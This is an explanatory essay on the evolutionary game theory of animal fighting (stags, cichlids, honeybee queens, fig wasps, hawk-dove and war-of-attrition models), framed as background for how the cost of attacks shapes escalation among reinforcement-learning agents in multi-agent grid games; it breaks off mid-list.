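# How the cost of harmful actions shapes whether learned agents escalate conflict

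## Fighting, cost and learning: the background

Animals of the same species compete for food, territory and mates. Many have weapons that could kill a rival, but most of their disputes end without serious injury. Males of many venomous snake species, for example, wrestle without biting. *The Fighting Behavior of Animals* (Eibl-Eibesfeldt, 1961) describes such a match, in which the winner pins the loser under its weight for a moment and then lets it escape. Biologists have long asked why animals that could kill their rivals seldom do.

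A similar question arises for programs that learn from reward. In many of the simulated worlds where these programs compete for resources, one program can disable another, and they start with no inhibition against doing so. Whether they learn to hold back or to attack at every chance depends on the benefit and cost of an attack. Biologists eventually explained the snakes' behavior in much the same terms.

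### Restraint among well-armed animals

Red deer stags compete for groups of females during the autumn rut. Two rivals usually begin at a distance, roaring and showing their antlers. If neither leaves, they may walk side by side for a while. A stag that is smaller than its rival generally moves away during this display, according to Deer Industry New Zealand's *Stags and antlers*. When evenly matched stags both refuse to yield, they lower their heads, lock antlers and push.

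Escalation means moving from harmless behaviour (display, waiting, yielding) to an act that can injure or remove a rival, or from one such act to a more serious one. The stags escalate when they stop walking and lock antlers. One of them escalates again if he twists the other off balance and stabs at the exposed body with his antlers. Biologists use the term ritualized fighting for contests that rivals settle by displays or by trials of strength that rarely injure. John Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) separates displays, which the more persistent animal wins, from what he called tournaments, such as a pushing match with locked antlers, which size, strength and health decide.

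How often such contests cause injury depends on what one counts. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reported that on the Scottish island of Rum, as many as 6% of rutting stags are permanently injured each year, and about a quarter show some damage, including broken antlers. In two samples of Russian red deer, 13% and 29% of adult male deaths occurred during the rut. The Rum figures are per stag per season, so the risk in any single encounter is lower, but it accumulates over repeated encounters and seasons. If fights kill 4% of bull moose a year, more than 30% of bulls will die that way over ten years of rutting.

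Stags are also selective about when they take these risks. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found in *The logical stag* that they fight most often and most intensely where the potential benefits are high, and tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat. The puzzle is therefore why animals that sometimes fight dangerously don't do so in most of their disputes.

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), looked for the answer in the welfare of the species. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books review of a later book by Maynard Smith, retells a well-known case from Lorenz's *On Aggression* (published in German in 1963). Two male cichlid fish begin with broadside displays, then beat their tails, and finally grip and pull each other by the mouth. Sometimes one fish turns to grip a few seconds too early and finds the other's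 bare flank in front of its teeth, but it does not bite.

Lorenz thought animals showed this restraint because a species is better off when its members do not maim one another. He also expected the strongest inhibitions in the best-armed species, as Johan van der Dennen recounts in the Human Ethology Bulletin (2011). On this view, humans needed no such inhibitions until they invented weapons, because they could not kill quickly with their bodies. Explaining restraint by its benefit to the species was common at the time. Julian Huxley had argued in 1956, as Maynard Smith recounts, that animals seldom use their worst weapons on their own kind because a species that did so would be less likely to survive. The reviewer thought Lorenz had probably exaggerated how much restraint there is, and the injuries on Rum also suggest this, but some restraint is real and needs to be explained.

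Natural selection works mainly through the offspring of individuals. If every fish in a population held back in fights, one that bit its opponent's exposed flank would win more contests, and its descendants would displace the restrained fish even if this harmed the species. Selection between groups could in principle oppose this, but Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, judged it effective only in rather special circumstances. They concluded that restraint must somehow benefit the individual that shows it.

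### What makes a way of fighting stable

Such an explanation depends on whether, in a population where nearly every animal fights the same way, an individual that fights differently would leave more offspring. A strategy here is a rule that determines what an animal does in any situation it may meet, and no one assumes that the animal works out the rule for itself.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, set out the two conditions it has to meet. No mutant, meaning a rare individual with a different strategy, may do better against the common strategy than the common strategy does against itself. And if some mutant does exactly as well against the common strategy, then the common strategy must do better against that mutant than the mutant does against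 its own kind. With E(A, B) for the average payoff to A when it meets B, a common strategy S is an ESS if every mutant M satisfies

E(M, S) ≤ E(S, S), and also E(M, M) < E(S, M) wherever the first two payoffs are equal.

The condition on ties is needed because a mutant that does only as well as the residents can still become more common by chance, even though selection doesn't favor it. Mutants then begin to meet one another, and the residents can resist invasion only if they do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

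A population can be at an ESS even when everyone would do better if all held back, because attackers could invade a population that held back. An ESS can also be a mixture, in which some individuals always attack and others never do, or each individual attacks in a fixed share of its contests. Some games have several ESSs, and where a population ends up depends on where it started. For behaviour that varies by degrees, Leimar and McNamara add a separate test of whether selection returns a population to the stable point after it has been pushed away.

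### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that the designer of the environment attaches to events, such as 1 for collecting an apple. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that sets the probability of each available action given what the agent observes.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a common method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward that each action would bring in each situation, and a neural network stores these estimates. The agent acts, receives a reward, observes the new situation and corrects the estimate:

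new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate)

The number α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away has the weight γ^t. With the value of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used, an apple 20 steps ahead is worth 0.82 of an apple now, and an apple 100 steps ahead is worth 0.37. With a discount factor of 0.9, the apple 20 steps ahead would be worth 0.12. The discount factor matters for fighting because the reward for an attack often comes only later, once the rival is out of the way, so an agent with a high discount factor may attack when one with a low discount factor would not.

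The agent acts at random with some probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the 2017 experiments, that probability fell from 1 to 0.1 during training. Without this exploration, an agent that had never attacked would never learn the results of attacking.

In multi-agent training, several agents learn in the same environment at once. In the simplest arrangement, the agents are independent, meaning that each treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about what they are learning. The environment each agent faces therefore keeps changing, since a rival that was harmless early in training may be dangerous later.

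Learning from reward resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to be useful. Random exploration supplies new behaviour much as mutation does, and behaviour that brings more reward, given what the other agents are currently doing, becomes more common. Maynard Smith justified applying game theory to animals by pointing out that very different outcomes, such as an injury and a won territory, can be measured on a single scale, their effect on reproductive success. Reward likewise puts an artificial agent's different outcomes on a single scale.

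Selection, though, changes how common a behavior is in a population over generations, through who leaves offspring, while reinforcement learning changes a single agent's policy during training by correcting the agent's estimates. A stag that dies in a fight leaves no more offspring, but an agent that drops out of a game usually returns after a while and loses only the reward it missed. A wound also lowers a stag's fitness in any case, whereas a hit on a software agent reduces its reward only if the designer writes rules that subtract reward or stop the agent from collecting any. An ESS is therefore at best a guess about how learning agents will end up behaving, and it has to be tested by experiment.

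Many of those experiments use a kind of game that Leibo and colleagues defined. They began with the ordinary social dilemma, in which two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. The game is a dilemma when players do better by both cooperating than by both defecting (R > P), being exploited (R > S) or taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S), but still have a reason to defect. That reason may be greed (T > R), fear of a partner who defects (P > S), or both. In Chicken, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, the only reason to defect is greed.

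A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which the policies that benefit an individual also harm the group. Cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies rather than single actions, so researchers classify policies by their behavior, such as how often they attack. They then have the policies play one another and check whether the long-run rewards satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma.

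Agents in these grid worlds usually attack with a tagging beam, which temporarily removes another agent or reduces its reward. The beam travels in a straight line in the direction the agent is facing. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game from the 2017 work, two hits remove a rival for a set number of steps, and the hits themselves don't change either agent's reward. Firing at a rival is escalation in the sense defined for the stags. The harmless alternatives are collecting elsewhere, waiting and moving away.

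### Who pays for a fight

"Cost" can refer to three quantities here, each borne by a different party. The injury cost, C, is what the loser of an escalated fight loses. The attacker's cost, k, is what an agent loses by attacking, whether or not it wins. Clutton-Brock notes, for example, that fights between male deer can harm the winner too. The victim's damage, d, is what an agent loses when another attacks it, even if it did not fight.

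An attacker can also gain afterwards because its victim is weakened or absent, and this benefit is called the removal gain, g. For example, Leimar and McNamara report that newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, and that at most one of them can inherit the colony. Finally, a sanction is a cost that another agent or the environment imposes on an agent because of what it did.

| Quantity | Who bears or receives it | Among animals | In software |
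|---|---|---|---|
| Injury cost, C | The loser of an escalated fight | A stag loses an antler fight and carries a permanent injury | Both agents attack in Chicken and get 0 each, where backing down would have brought 1 |
| Attacker's cost, k | The attacker, win or lose | A stag wins but breaks an antler | The environment deducts reward for every shot |
| Victim's damage, d | The victim, even if it did not fight | A displaying cichlid takes a bite in its bare flank | A tagged agent misses apples it would have collected |
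| Removal gain, g | The attacker, as a benefit | A queen kills her rival and inherits the colony | The attacker collects the apples that the absent agent would have taken |
| Sanction | The attacker, because of its act | A rival that was only displaying answers a dangerous blow in kind | Another agent tags the attacker, or the environment fines it |

With V for the value of the contested resource, the attacker's own account, compared with leaving the rival alone, comes to roughly this:

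net gain = added chance of winning × V + g − k − chance of losing a fight × C − expected sanctions

The sum does not include the victim's damage, so an agent that maximizes its own reward has no reason to avoid hurting others, however badly, unless the harm lowers its reward through some other term. In an apple-collecting game, greater harm to the victim can even benefit the attacker, because the attacker picks up most of the apples that a tagged agent misses. A rule that lengthens the victim's absence therefore raises both d and g. Leibo and colleagues call the length of that absence the "conflict-cost", although it falls on whichever agent gets hit.

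A fine that the environment deducts automatically for every attack enters the sum exactly as k does. A sanction from another agent is less certain, because that agent has to notice the attack and be willing to respond, often at some loss to itself. Retaliation by the victim works through C, since it turns an unopposed attack into a fight that the attacker may lose. An attacker risks C only when it meets a rival that fights, so the same injury cost can deter attacks strongly in a population of fighters but hardly at all in one that always retreats.

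## The risk of injury and the value of the future

An attacker's risk of injury depends on how many of its rivals fight back, which in turn depends on how much an injury would harm them. Evolutionary game theory solves for both together. The first attempt, by Maynard Smith and Price in 1973, seems to have drawn on the Cold War. Leimar and McNamara recount that George Price knew the theory of nuclear deterrence well and once had a contract for a book on the Cold War. In 1968 he sent *Nature* a manuscript on antlers and combat, which the editors rejected as too long but which impressed Maynard Smith, who had reviewed it. The central strategy in their 1973 paper is to avoid dangerous fighting until the opponent starts it, and then to fight back.

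### Mice, hawks and retaliators

Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests as a series of alternating moves. On each move an animal could use a conventional tactic such as a display, use a dangerous tactic, or retreat and leave the prize to its rival. Every dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreated. All the animals had the same fighting ability and differed only in the rules they followed:

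- A mouse never uses dangerous tactics, and retreats as soon as its opponent uses one.
- A hawk uses dangerous tactics until it suffers a serious injury or its opponent retreats.
- A bully attacks an opponent that uses conventional tactics, turns conventional itself if the opponent attacks, and retreats from a second attack.
- A retaliator uses conventional tactics but answers a dangerous move with another.
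- A prober-retaliator does the same, except that on about one move in twenty it tries a dangerous tactic unprovoked. It keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't respond, and stops if the opponent retaliates.

An animal gained 60 points for a win, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. If it escaped serious injury, it also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest. It lost no points for retreating unhurt. The average scores after 2,000 contests for each pairing were as follows.

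| Opponent | Mouse scores | Hawk scores | Bully scores | Retaliator scores | Prober-retaliator scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row gives the scores in a population made up almost entirely of one type. Among hawks, a hawk averages −19.5 while a mouse gets 19.5, so hawks become rarer. Among mice, hawks and bullies score 80 against the mice's 29, so mice become rarer too. Among retaliators, no type outscores them, and a hawk averages −18.1. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the retaliator is an ESS, and that selection on individuals can therefore explain restraint.

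In *Nature* in 1975, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves questioned the numbers, and the published table has two problems. One is that mice and retaliators both score 29.0 among retaliators, because neither type ever starts a fight. When scores are tied like this, an ESS has to do better against mice than mice do against each other, but retaliators and mice both score 29.0 against mice too. Retaliator is therefore not an ESS by Maynard Smith and Price's own definition. Mice can drift into the population, and once they exceed about 7% of it, prober-retaliators do better than retaliators by exploiting them. Maynard Smith and Price gave the 7% figure themselves, and expected a population made up mainly of these two restrained types.

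The other difficulty, which Maynard Smith and Price did not discuss, is that the table allows a stable population with no restraint. In a mixture of about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, both types average 20.4 points. A retaliator entering this population would average 11.4, a prober-retaliator 13.6, and a mouse 19.5, which is only slightly worse than the residents. So even if the scores are right, the simulation shows only that restraint can persist once it is common. A population that started with hawks and bullies could stay violent.

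The outcome also depends on the chance of injury and on how many points an animal loses by being injured or retreating. If each dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing serious injury, the hawk becomes stable, because whoever strikes first usually wins. The hawk also wins if an animal that retreats unhurt loses 100 points, the same as for a serious injury. That would describe an animal that fights once in its life and leaves no offspring if it loses. Raising the penalty for serious injury to 500 points describes a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, and favors caution even more strongly. Maynard Smith and Price explained restraint by retaliation, which lowers the hawks' score, and by future chances to mate, which mean that an animal loses little by retreating.

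### The hawk-dove game

Many writers credit the 1973 paper with a simpler model, the hawk-dove game. For example, *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) attributes the game to Maynard Smith in 1973. Leimar and McNamara point out that the 1973 paper does not contain the game, and they instead cite two works from 1976, including *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976).

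Two equally strong rivals meet over a resource worth V, and each plays either hawk or dove. A hawk fights. A dove displays, and retreats if the rival attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or of losing the fight and paying the injury cost C. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, and two doves get half each on average. The payoffs to the animal named on the left, in the form that Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017) use in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, are:

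| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

In a population of doves, a rare hawk earns V while the doves earn V/2, so a population of only doves is never stable. A rare dove among hawks earns 0, and the hawks resist it if the (V − C)/2 they earn against each other is positive, which is true when V exceeds C. Every animal then fights, although they would all do better if all were doves.

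When C exceeds V, a rare dove does better than the hawks around it, and the population settles on a mixture. If p is the share of hawks, the two strategies earn the same when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

and solving this gives p = V/C.

The mixture also passes the test for ties. A mutant that plays hawk with some other probability q does exactly as well against the mixture as the residents do. But residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. The difference is C(p − q)²/2, which is positive for every q other than p, so the mixture is an ESS.

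The 1973 scores fit this simpler model quite well. They correspond roughly to V = 60 and C = 100, for which the formula gives 60% hawks. A simulated population of only mice and hawks would have settled at 57% hawks.

Yee's version uses a different threshold, with fighting stable when V/2 exceeds h. The two thresholds are equivalent because h is the expected harm to each fighter, while C falls only on the loser, so C equals 2h. In both versions, fighting is stable when the prize is worth more than the total harm in a fight between hawks.

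### Why a moderate cost can be the worst

The hawk share is the result that textbooks usually report. It gives the impression that a higher injury cost always makes a population safer, but the damage done per contest follows a different pattern. With V = 10, the stable outcomes are:

| Injury cost C | Share of hawks | Contests that become fights | Expected injury per contest | Average payoff per animal |
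|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 1 | 4.5 |

When C is below V, every contest is a fight that injures the loser, so expected injury per contest is C. When C is above V, a fight happens only when two hawks meet, which has probability (V/C)², so expected injury is C × (V/C)², or V²/C. Expected injury therefore rises until C equals V and falls after that. At the peak, expected injury equals V, the value of the prize, and the average payoff is zero.

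Raising C from 5 to 10 doubles the damage and prevents no fights, because hawks still do better than doves. Injury falls below its level at C = 5 only when C exceeds 20. These figures describe populations that have already adjusted. If C suddenly rose from 10 to 20, expected injury would first jump to 20 per contest, then fall to 5 as hawks became rarer.

Larger groups show the same peak. In the version by Chen and colleagues, N animals meet, any doves leave, and the hawks fight until one has the resource and every other hawk has suffered the injury cost. Doves can survive once that cost exceeds V/(N − 1). For five animals and a resource worth 10, the threshold is 2.5 per loser, and the four losers' injuries again add up to 10.

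The model also treats contests between doves as costless, which they often aren't. Maynard Smith and Price analyzed contests in which neither animal can injure the other and the more persistent one wins. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a rival that waits slightly longer would always win. In the stable population, the cost x that an animal will accept before giving up varies at random with the density (1/V)·exp(−x/V), which has a mean of V. Each rival spends V/2 on average, so together they again use up the full value of the prize, even though neither can injure the other.

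Animals could avoid these losses by following a convention. Yee adds a "possessor" strategy to the game, which plays hawk when it holds the resource and dove when its rival does. If C exceeds V, this strategy is stable and nobody fights. If C is below V, hawks can still invade, so the convention fails in exactly the range where every contest is a fight. It is uncertain how far real animals rely on such conventions. Yee describes an experiment in which Larry Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies hold the same hilltop on alternate days. When he released them together, they fought for many minutes and injured each other seriously. Gilbert never finished or published the work because a virus killed his butterflies. Leimar and McNamara think that owners usually win mainly because they are stronger or value the territory more.

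### What an injury costs an animal

In a simulation the programmer chooses C, but an animal's injury cost depends on the life it would otherwise have had. Grafen's *Divisive asymmetries* defines this cost as the difference in expected future reproductive success between an animal that fights and loses and one that plays dove. *Longevity suppresses conflict in animal societies* (Port and Cant, 2013) notes that for many animals the main cost of conflict is a higher risk of death. The same wound therefore has a large cost for a young animal with many breeding seasons ahead and a small cost for one that would never have bred again. Even a fight that always kills the loser has a C of almost zero if the loser had no other chance to reproduce.

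Grafen also observes that V and C depend on how the rest of the population behaves. Where animals respect ownership, the winner of a territory is likely to keep it for a long time, so winning is worth more than it is where territories often change hands. A modeler therefore can't always follow the basic game in setting V and C first and then working out the behavior.

### When fighting to the death pays

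Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar used this idea in *The Evolution of Fatal Fighting* (1990) to explain why some animals regularly kill their rivals. They assume that selection acts on fighting behavior through its effect on lifetime reproduction. Let V be the number of offspring an animal can expect from winning, and Vo the number it can expect from the rest of its life, regardless of the outcome of this contest.

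It also assumes that an animal keeps Vo if it retreats and loses Vo if it dies, so the injury cost of a fatal fight is Vo. Replacing C with Vo in the hawk-dove game shows that equally matched, unrelated rivals should fight whenever V exceeds Vo.

Weaker animals normally back down, which is usually how contests end early. An animal with probability a of winning a fight to the death gains from fighting if aV exceeds (1 − a)Vo. With a one-in-ten chance, it should fight only if the prize is worth more than nine times its remaining future. As the value of that future, Vo, approaches zero, however, any chance of winning is enough, so neither side has a reason to withdraw and one of them dies. Moore (2008) notes that, under these conditions, theory predicts that animals may fight without first assessing the opponent.

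Kinship raises the bar, since killing a relative destroys some of one's own genes. Enquist and Leimar's condition, as Cronin and Monnin (2010) state it in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, is that fatal fighting can arise when

Vo/V < 1 − r

where r is the relatedness of the rivals, from 0 for unrelated animals to 1 for clones. Full sisters among ants have an r of 0.75, so for them the future must be worth less than a quarter of the prize. A contest near the end of an animal's reproductive life should be more dangerous than the same contest earlier on, and a later section looks for a similar effect in language-model agents that face a deadline.

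### Queens, wasps and spiders

Honeybee queens are the standard example. When an old queen leaves with a swarm of workers, the colony rears several daughter queens, and only one can inherit the nest. The first to emerge may kill her rivals while they are still in their cells. If several emerge together, they grapple and try to sting each other. *Self Assessment in Insects* (Dietemann, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) reports that 44% of queens die in their cells, where they cannot fight back or escape. Duels kill 36% of those that emerge, or about a fifth of all the queens reared.

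A queen can also leave with a secondary swarm. Gilley and Tarpy (2005), in *Three mechanisms of queen elimination in swarming honey bee colonies*, followed 13 colonies in glass-sided hives. In some colonies, some queens fought duels and others left in secondary swarms. In the rest, the first queen to emerge destroyed all her rivals in their cells, and no duels took place. So the future of a queen that does not win the original colony can still have some value, although Dietemann and colleagues say a secondary swarm has a low chance of founding a colony.

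Their own experiment makes this small future look important. They cut off two thirds of one mandible from some queens, which left them unable to grip an opponent well enough to sting her. In three hives with three intact queens each, fights began after 26 minutes on average and continued until one queen was left. In three hives where every queen had a cut mandible, no fights took place in five days. These queens moved about and inspected cells as much as intact ones did, so the operation had not made them inactive. In three more hives, each with one intact queen and two injured ones, the injured queens fought the intact queen and each other once the intact queen had attacked them, but none of these fights was fatal. Dietemann and colleagues suggest that weak queens avoid fights they would probably lose because they may still be able to leave with a swarm. The result is only suggestive, with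 three hives per group, but the all-intact and all-injured hives differed very sharply.

Fig wasp species differ in how much each mating is worth, which lets biologists compare many of them. Wingless males hatch inside a fig and mate there before the females fly away. In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin describe species whose males have armored bodies and huge mandibles that can cut off a rival's legs or head. If few females develop in a fig, each one is a large share of a male's lifetime mating opportunities, so the theory predicts more severe fighting.

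Data from 25 species in Malaysian figs support this. The average number of females per fig ranged from 1.7 to about 575. Researchers scored each male's injuries from 0 to 8, with half a point for a lost antenna and 8 for wounds such as a severed head. Average scores for each species ranged from 0.05 to 5.5, and in the most violent species 48% of males had wounds in the top category. Males had worse injuries on average in species with fewer females per fig. The number of females explained 28% of the variation in average injury after a correction for shared ancestry (p = 0.03). The link was weaker for the share of males with the worst injuries, and was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the species that pollinate figs.

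Relatedness explained only 6% of the variation in average injury, which was not significant. West and colleagues explain that males compete only with others in the same fig. If a male spares his brother, the brother takes extra matings from other males who are, on average, just as closely related. Brothers even fight in some pollinating species, which biologists had long thought peaceful.

Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are hard to find and therefore valuable. Leimar and McNamara report that a model of dangerous fighting matched observed contests, including whether they ended in a lethal injury or in one male giving up. But they fitted the model's parameters to the data, so the match is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

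### Does life history decide?

From cases like these, Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's life history, meaning its prospects of surviving and reproducing after the contest, determines how much it stands to lose by fighting, and that this essentially determines when to expect dangerous fights. They do not consider the threat of retaliation the crucial factor. They also cite the evolution of weapons as support. In many species, small and dangerous weapons such as short, sharp horns have evolved into large structures that rivals use for display and pushing, but the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps have remained efficient at killing.

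Some queens of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* seem to have nothing to lose but still refuse to fight, which would count against this view. A colony that has lost its queen rears several replacements, but only one survives. In *Bourgeois queens and high stakes games in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis* (2009), Cronin and Monnin removed the queens from 30 colonies and divided each colony in two. In the 50 groups where one of two new queens prevailed, the first-born won 76% of the time. Second-born queens crouched or lay still when the first-born bit them. The researchers never saw a second-born queen retaliate against the first-born, defend herself or try to get away, even though workers usually killed the loser and she had almost no chance of reproducing elsewhere.

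Cronin and Monnin's 2010 model explains this by the risk that both queens die. If the second-born yields, her sister inherits the colony, which is worth rV to her. If she fights with an even chance of winning, and d is the probability that neither survives, she can expect (1 − d)(V + rV)/2. Yielding is better when

d > (1 − r)/(1 + r)

For full sisters this is 1/7, so a queen should accept her own death rather than fight if the fight has more than about a 14% chance of killing both. An unrelated queen should always fight, and unrelated founding queens of several other ant species do. The wasps differ because the remaining males in a fig can still mate with the females if two males kill each other, while an ant colony that loses both queens may be unable to rear another.

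The model was built to explain these ants, though, and nobody has measured d. In half of the groups, Cronin and Monnin had also cut one of the first-born's mandibles so she could not bite effectively. A second-born queen should then have had much more reason to fight, but none did, and the first-born prevailed as often as before. Cronin and Monnin suggest that queens have not evolved the ability to assess a sister's strength because sisters normally differ too little in it. Alternatively, workers may choose the winner, in which case fighting might not improve the second-born's chances much. Either way, the lack of a future is not enough to produce a fight unless fighting also offers a real chance of gaining something.

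The honeybee experiment is a problem for the strong form of the verdict. All the queens belonged to the same species and competed for the same kind of prize, but intact queens fought until one was left, while injured queens housed only with each other did not fight. Their poor chance of winning seems to have kept them from starting fights, though they did fight when an intact queen attacked them. The opponent also matters in the 1973 table, where a hawk gains 80 points against a mouse and loses 18 against a retaliator, although its future is the same in both contests.

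An attacker's expected loss is the chance that its rival fights back and wins, multiplied by the future the attacker would then lose. The first factor depends on the rival's ability to retaliate, and the second on the attacker's life history. If either is close to zero, little deters an attack. Life history differs enormously between a fig wasp and a stag, so it probably explains most of the difference between species that kill and species that display. Within a species, whether an animal attacks can depend much more on what its rival can do.

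The clearest evidence against Leimar and McNamara would be a long-lived species whose members have many later chances to breed but still kill each other in most disputes. The red deer on Rum fall far short of this, even with a permanent injury rate of 6% a year. But the comparison between species is weakened because the animals with the poorest prospects often also have nowhere to go. A wingless male wasp can't leave the fig, and a young queen can't leave her cell. Some of the violence that biologists attribute to a short future may therefore come from the lack of an exit.

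### The assumption that retreat is safe

The hawk-dove game assumes that a dove always retreats from a hawk uninjured, so the dove loses only the resource and its payoff is 0. The 1973 simulation made the same assumption about mice, which retreated before they could be seriously injured. A mouse that met a hawk scored 19.5 points, nearly the maximum of 20 for saving time and energy.

A high injury cost, C, makes hawks rare in the stable population only because doves avoid injury by not fighting. If hawks could also hurt animals that never fought back, playing dove would lose some or all of its advantage. The model leaves out this damage to the victim, d. Raising d can have the opposite effect from raising C, as explained in the later section on damage to the victim.

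## Judging a rival's strength before a costly fight

An animal that retreats unhurt has still used time and energy on the contest. If it was going to lose, it would have done better to leave at the start. Much of the theory of animal contests since 1974 concerns how a weaker animal could learn that it is weaker before it wastes much effort, and whether real animals try to find out.

### The war of attrition

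Biologists call a contest a war of attrition when neither rival can injure the other and the more persistent one wins. Equally strong rivals have no difference in strength to discover during the contest. We can model it by having each rival lose c points for every minute it stays.

Suppose one animal has already waited for some time. Another minute costs it c, and brings V if the rival happens to quit during that minute. Cost and benefit balance if rivals quit at a constant rate of c/V per minute. If they quit more slowly, leaving at once would pay better, and if they quit faster, outwaiting them would always pay. A constant quitting rate means that the times animals are prepared to wait follow an exponential distribution, with density

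(c/V) × exp(−ct/V)

and a mean of V/c. This is the distribution of acceptable costs that Maynard Smith derived in 1974, converted from points into minutes. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), prove that no other distribution is an ESS.

The contest ends when the less patient animal leaves, which takes V/(2c) minutes on average. If the prize is worth V = 10 points and each animal loses c = 1 point per minute, an average contest lasts 5 minutes and the two animals lose 10 points between them. If each animal instead loses a tenth of a point per minute, an average contest lasts 50 minutes and they still lose 10 points. Lowering the loss per minute therefore makes contests longer without reducing the average total loss.

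On average, an animal gains nothing from such a contest. But Maynard Smith argued that a population like this need not burn all the energy in its food by competing for it, because V measures only the difference between winning and losing. For a piece of food, that difference is the effort of finding another piece, which may be much less than the energy the food contains.

He also argued that an animal should not reveal how long it intends to wait. A rival that learned of a low limit would wait longer, so selection should favor animals that display at constant intensity until they leave. Results from a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish fit this prediction fairly well. Contests varied widely in length, and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

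Male dung flies, which wait at cow pats for females, also fit the theory. Fewer females arrive as a pat gets older, so each male has to decide when to leave for a fresh pat. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the males' waiting times follow the predicted distribution, and that males that leave early and late have equal mating success. But when two males struggle over the same female, size also seems to matter. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found in *Dung fly struggles* that the attacker is almost always larger than the male guarding her, and that males seem to adjust their behavior to their relative size.

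### What a weaker rival gains by knowing

In 1974, Geoffrey Parker made differences in fighting ability central to the theory. He introduced the idea of fighting ability, which biologists usually call resource-holding potential, to mean the capacity to win an all-out fight. He accepted that animals retaliate, as Leimar and McNamara recount, but argued that harmless acts such as pushing evolve because they show which animal would win if the fight became dangerous. Dangerous fights should then occur mainly between animals so evenly matched that harmless acts don't show which would win.

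The benefit to the weaker animal is easy to calculate. Let x be the stronger rival's chance of winning a fight. If the stronger animal is willing to fight, the weaker one expects (1 − x)V − xC from fighting and zero from leaving. It should leave whenever

x > V/(V + C)

With V = 10 and C = 5, an animal should leave if its rival has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Raising C to 10 only doubled the damage in the hawk-dove game, but here it lowers the threshold to one half, so an animal that knows it is weaker always leaves and nobody fights. A moderate injury cost can thus prevent fights between rivals who can tell which of them is stronger, even though it can do the most damage when they can't.

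A strategy based on judging a rival's size can be stable even if the judgment is often wrong. Maynard Smith and Parker modeled a population of large and small animals in which the larger always won, but each animal misjudged its relative size a third of the time. Escalating against rivals that seemed smaller and only displaying to those that seemed larger was stable for any injury cost between about 0.2 and 18 times the value of the prize. The injury cost mattered most when the rival seemed equal in size. Animals then always escalated if the injury cost was below the value of the prize, and never did if it was more than 2.7 times that value.

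Errors in judging size are more likely to cause a fight than a weak link between size and victory is. If both animals can see clearly whose horns are larger, they can use horn size to settle a dispute without fighting, even if it poorly predicts who would win. If they can't, both may believe they have the larger horns and fight.

In the model, when injury is severe and size is a poor guide to the winner, a population in which the larger animal always gives way can also be stable, because an animal that breaks the rule ends up in a dangerous fight. Maynard Smith and Parker thought this was unlikely in nature, partly because populations would more easily evolve the rule that the stronger wins.

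### Finding out during the contest

Animals often can't judge a stranger's strength by looking, so they have to learn it during the contest. Maynard Smith and Parker compared this to a butting match between rams. One ram is stronger and wins each round with a fixed probability. Both know how unequal they are, but not which of them is stronger. The prize is worth 10 points, and the penalties for losing the first five rounds are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in turn. A ram has to decide how many rounds to lose before leaving.

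| Stronger ram's chance of winning a round | Stable behavior |
|---|---|
| 95% or 100% | Leave after losing the first round |
| 85% or 90% | Leave after losing the second |
| 70% to 80% | Leave after losing the third |
| 50% | 28% leave after losing the first, 72% after losing the fourth |

A single defeat is convincing evidence of a rival's strength when one ram is much stronger than the other. If the rams are equal, a defeat doesn't help the loser predict the next round, and most rams go on to the fourth. A ram that loses all four rounds gives up 15 points over a prize worth 10.

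Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed this idea into the sequential assessment game in 1983. They treated each exchange between rivals as a noisy measurement of the difference in their fighting ability. The rivals estimate that difference from repeated exchanges, much as a statistician estimates an average from repeated samples.

1. Each animal begins without knowing whether it is the stronger.
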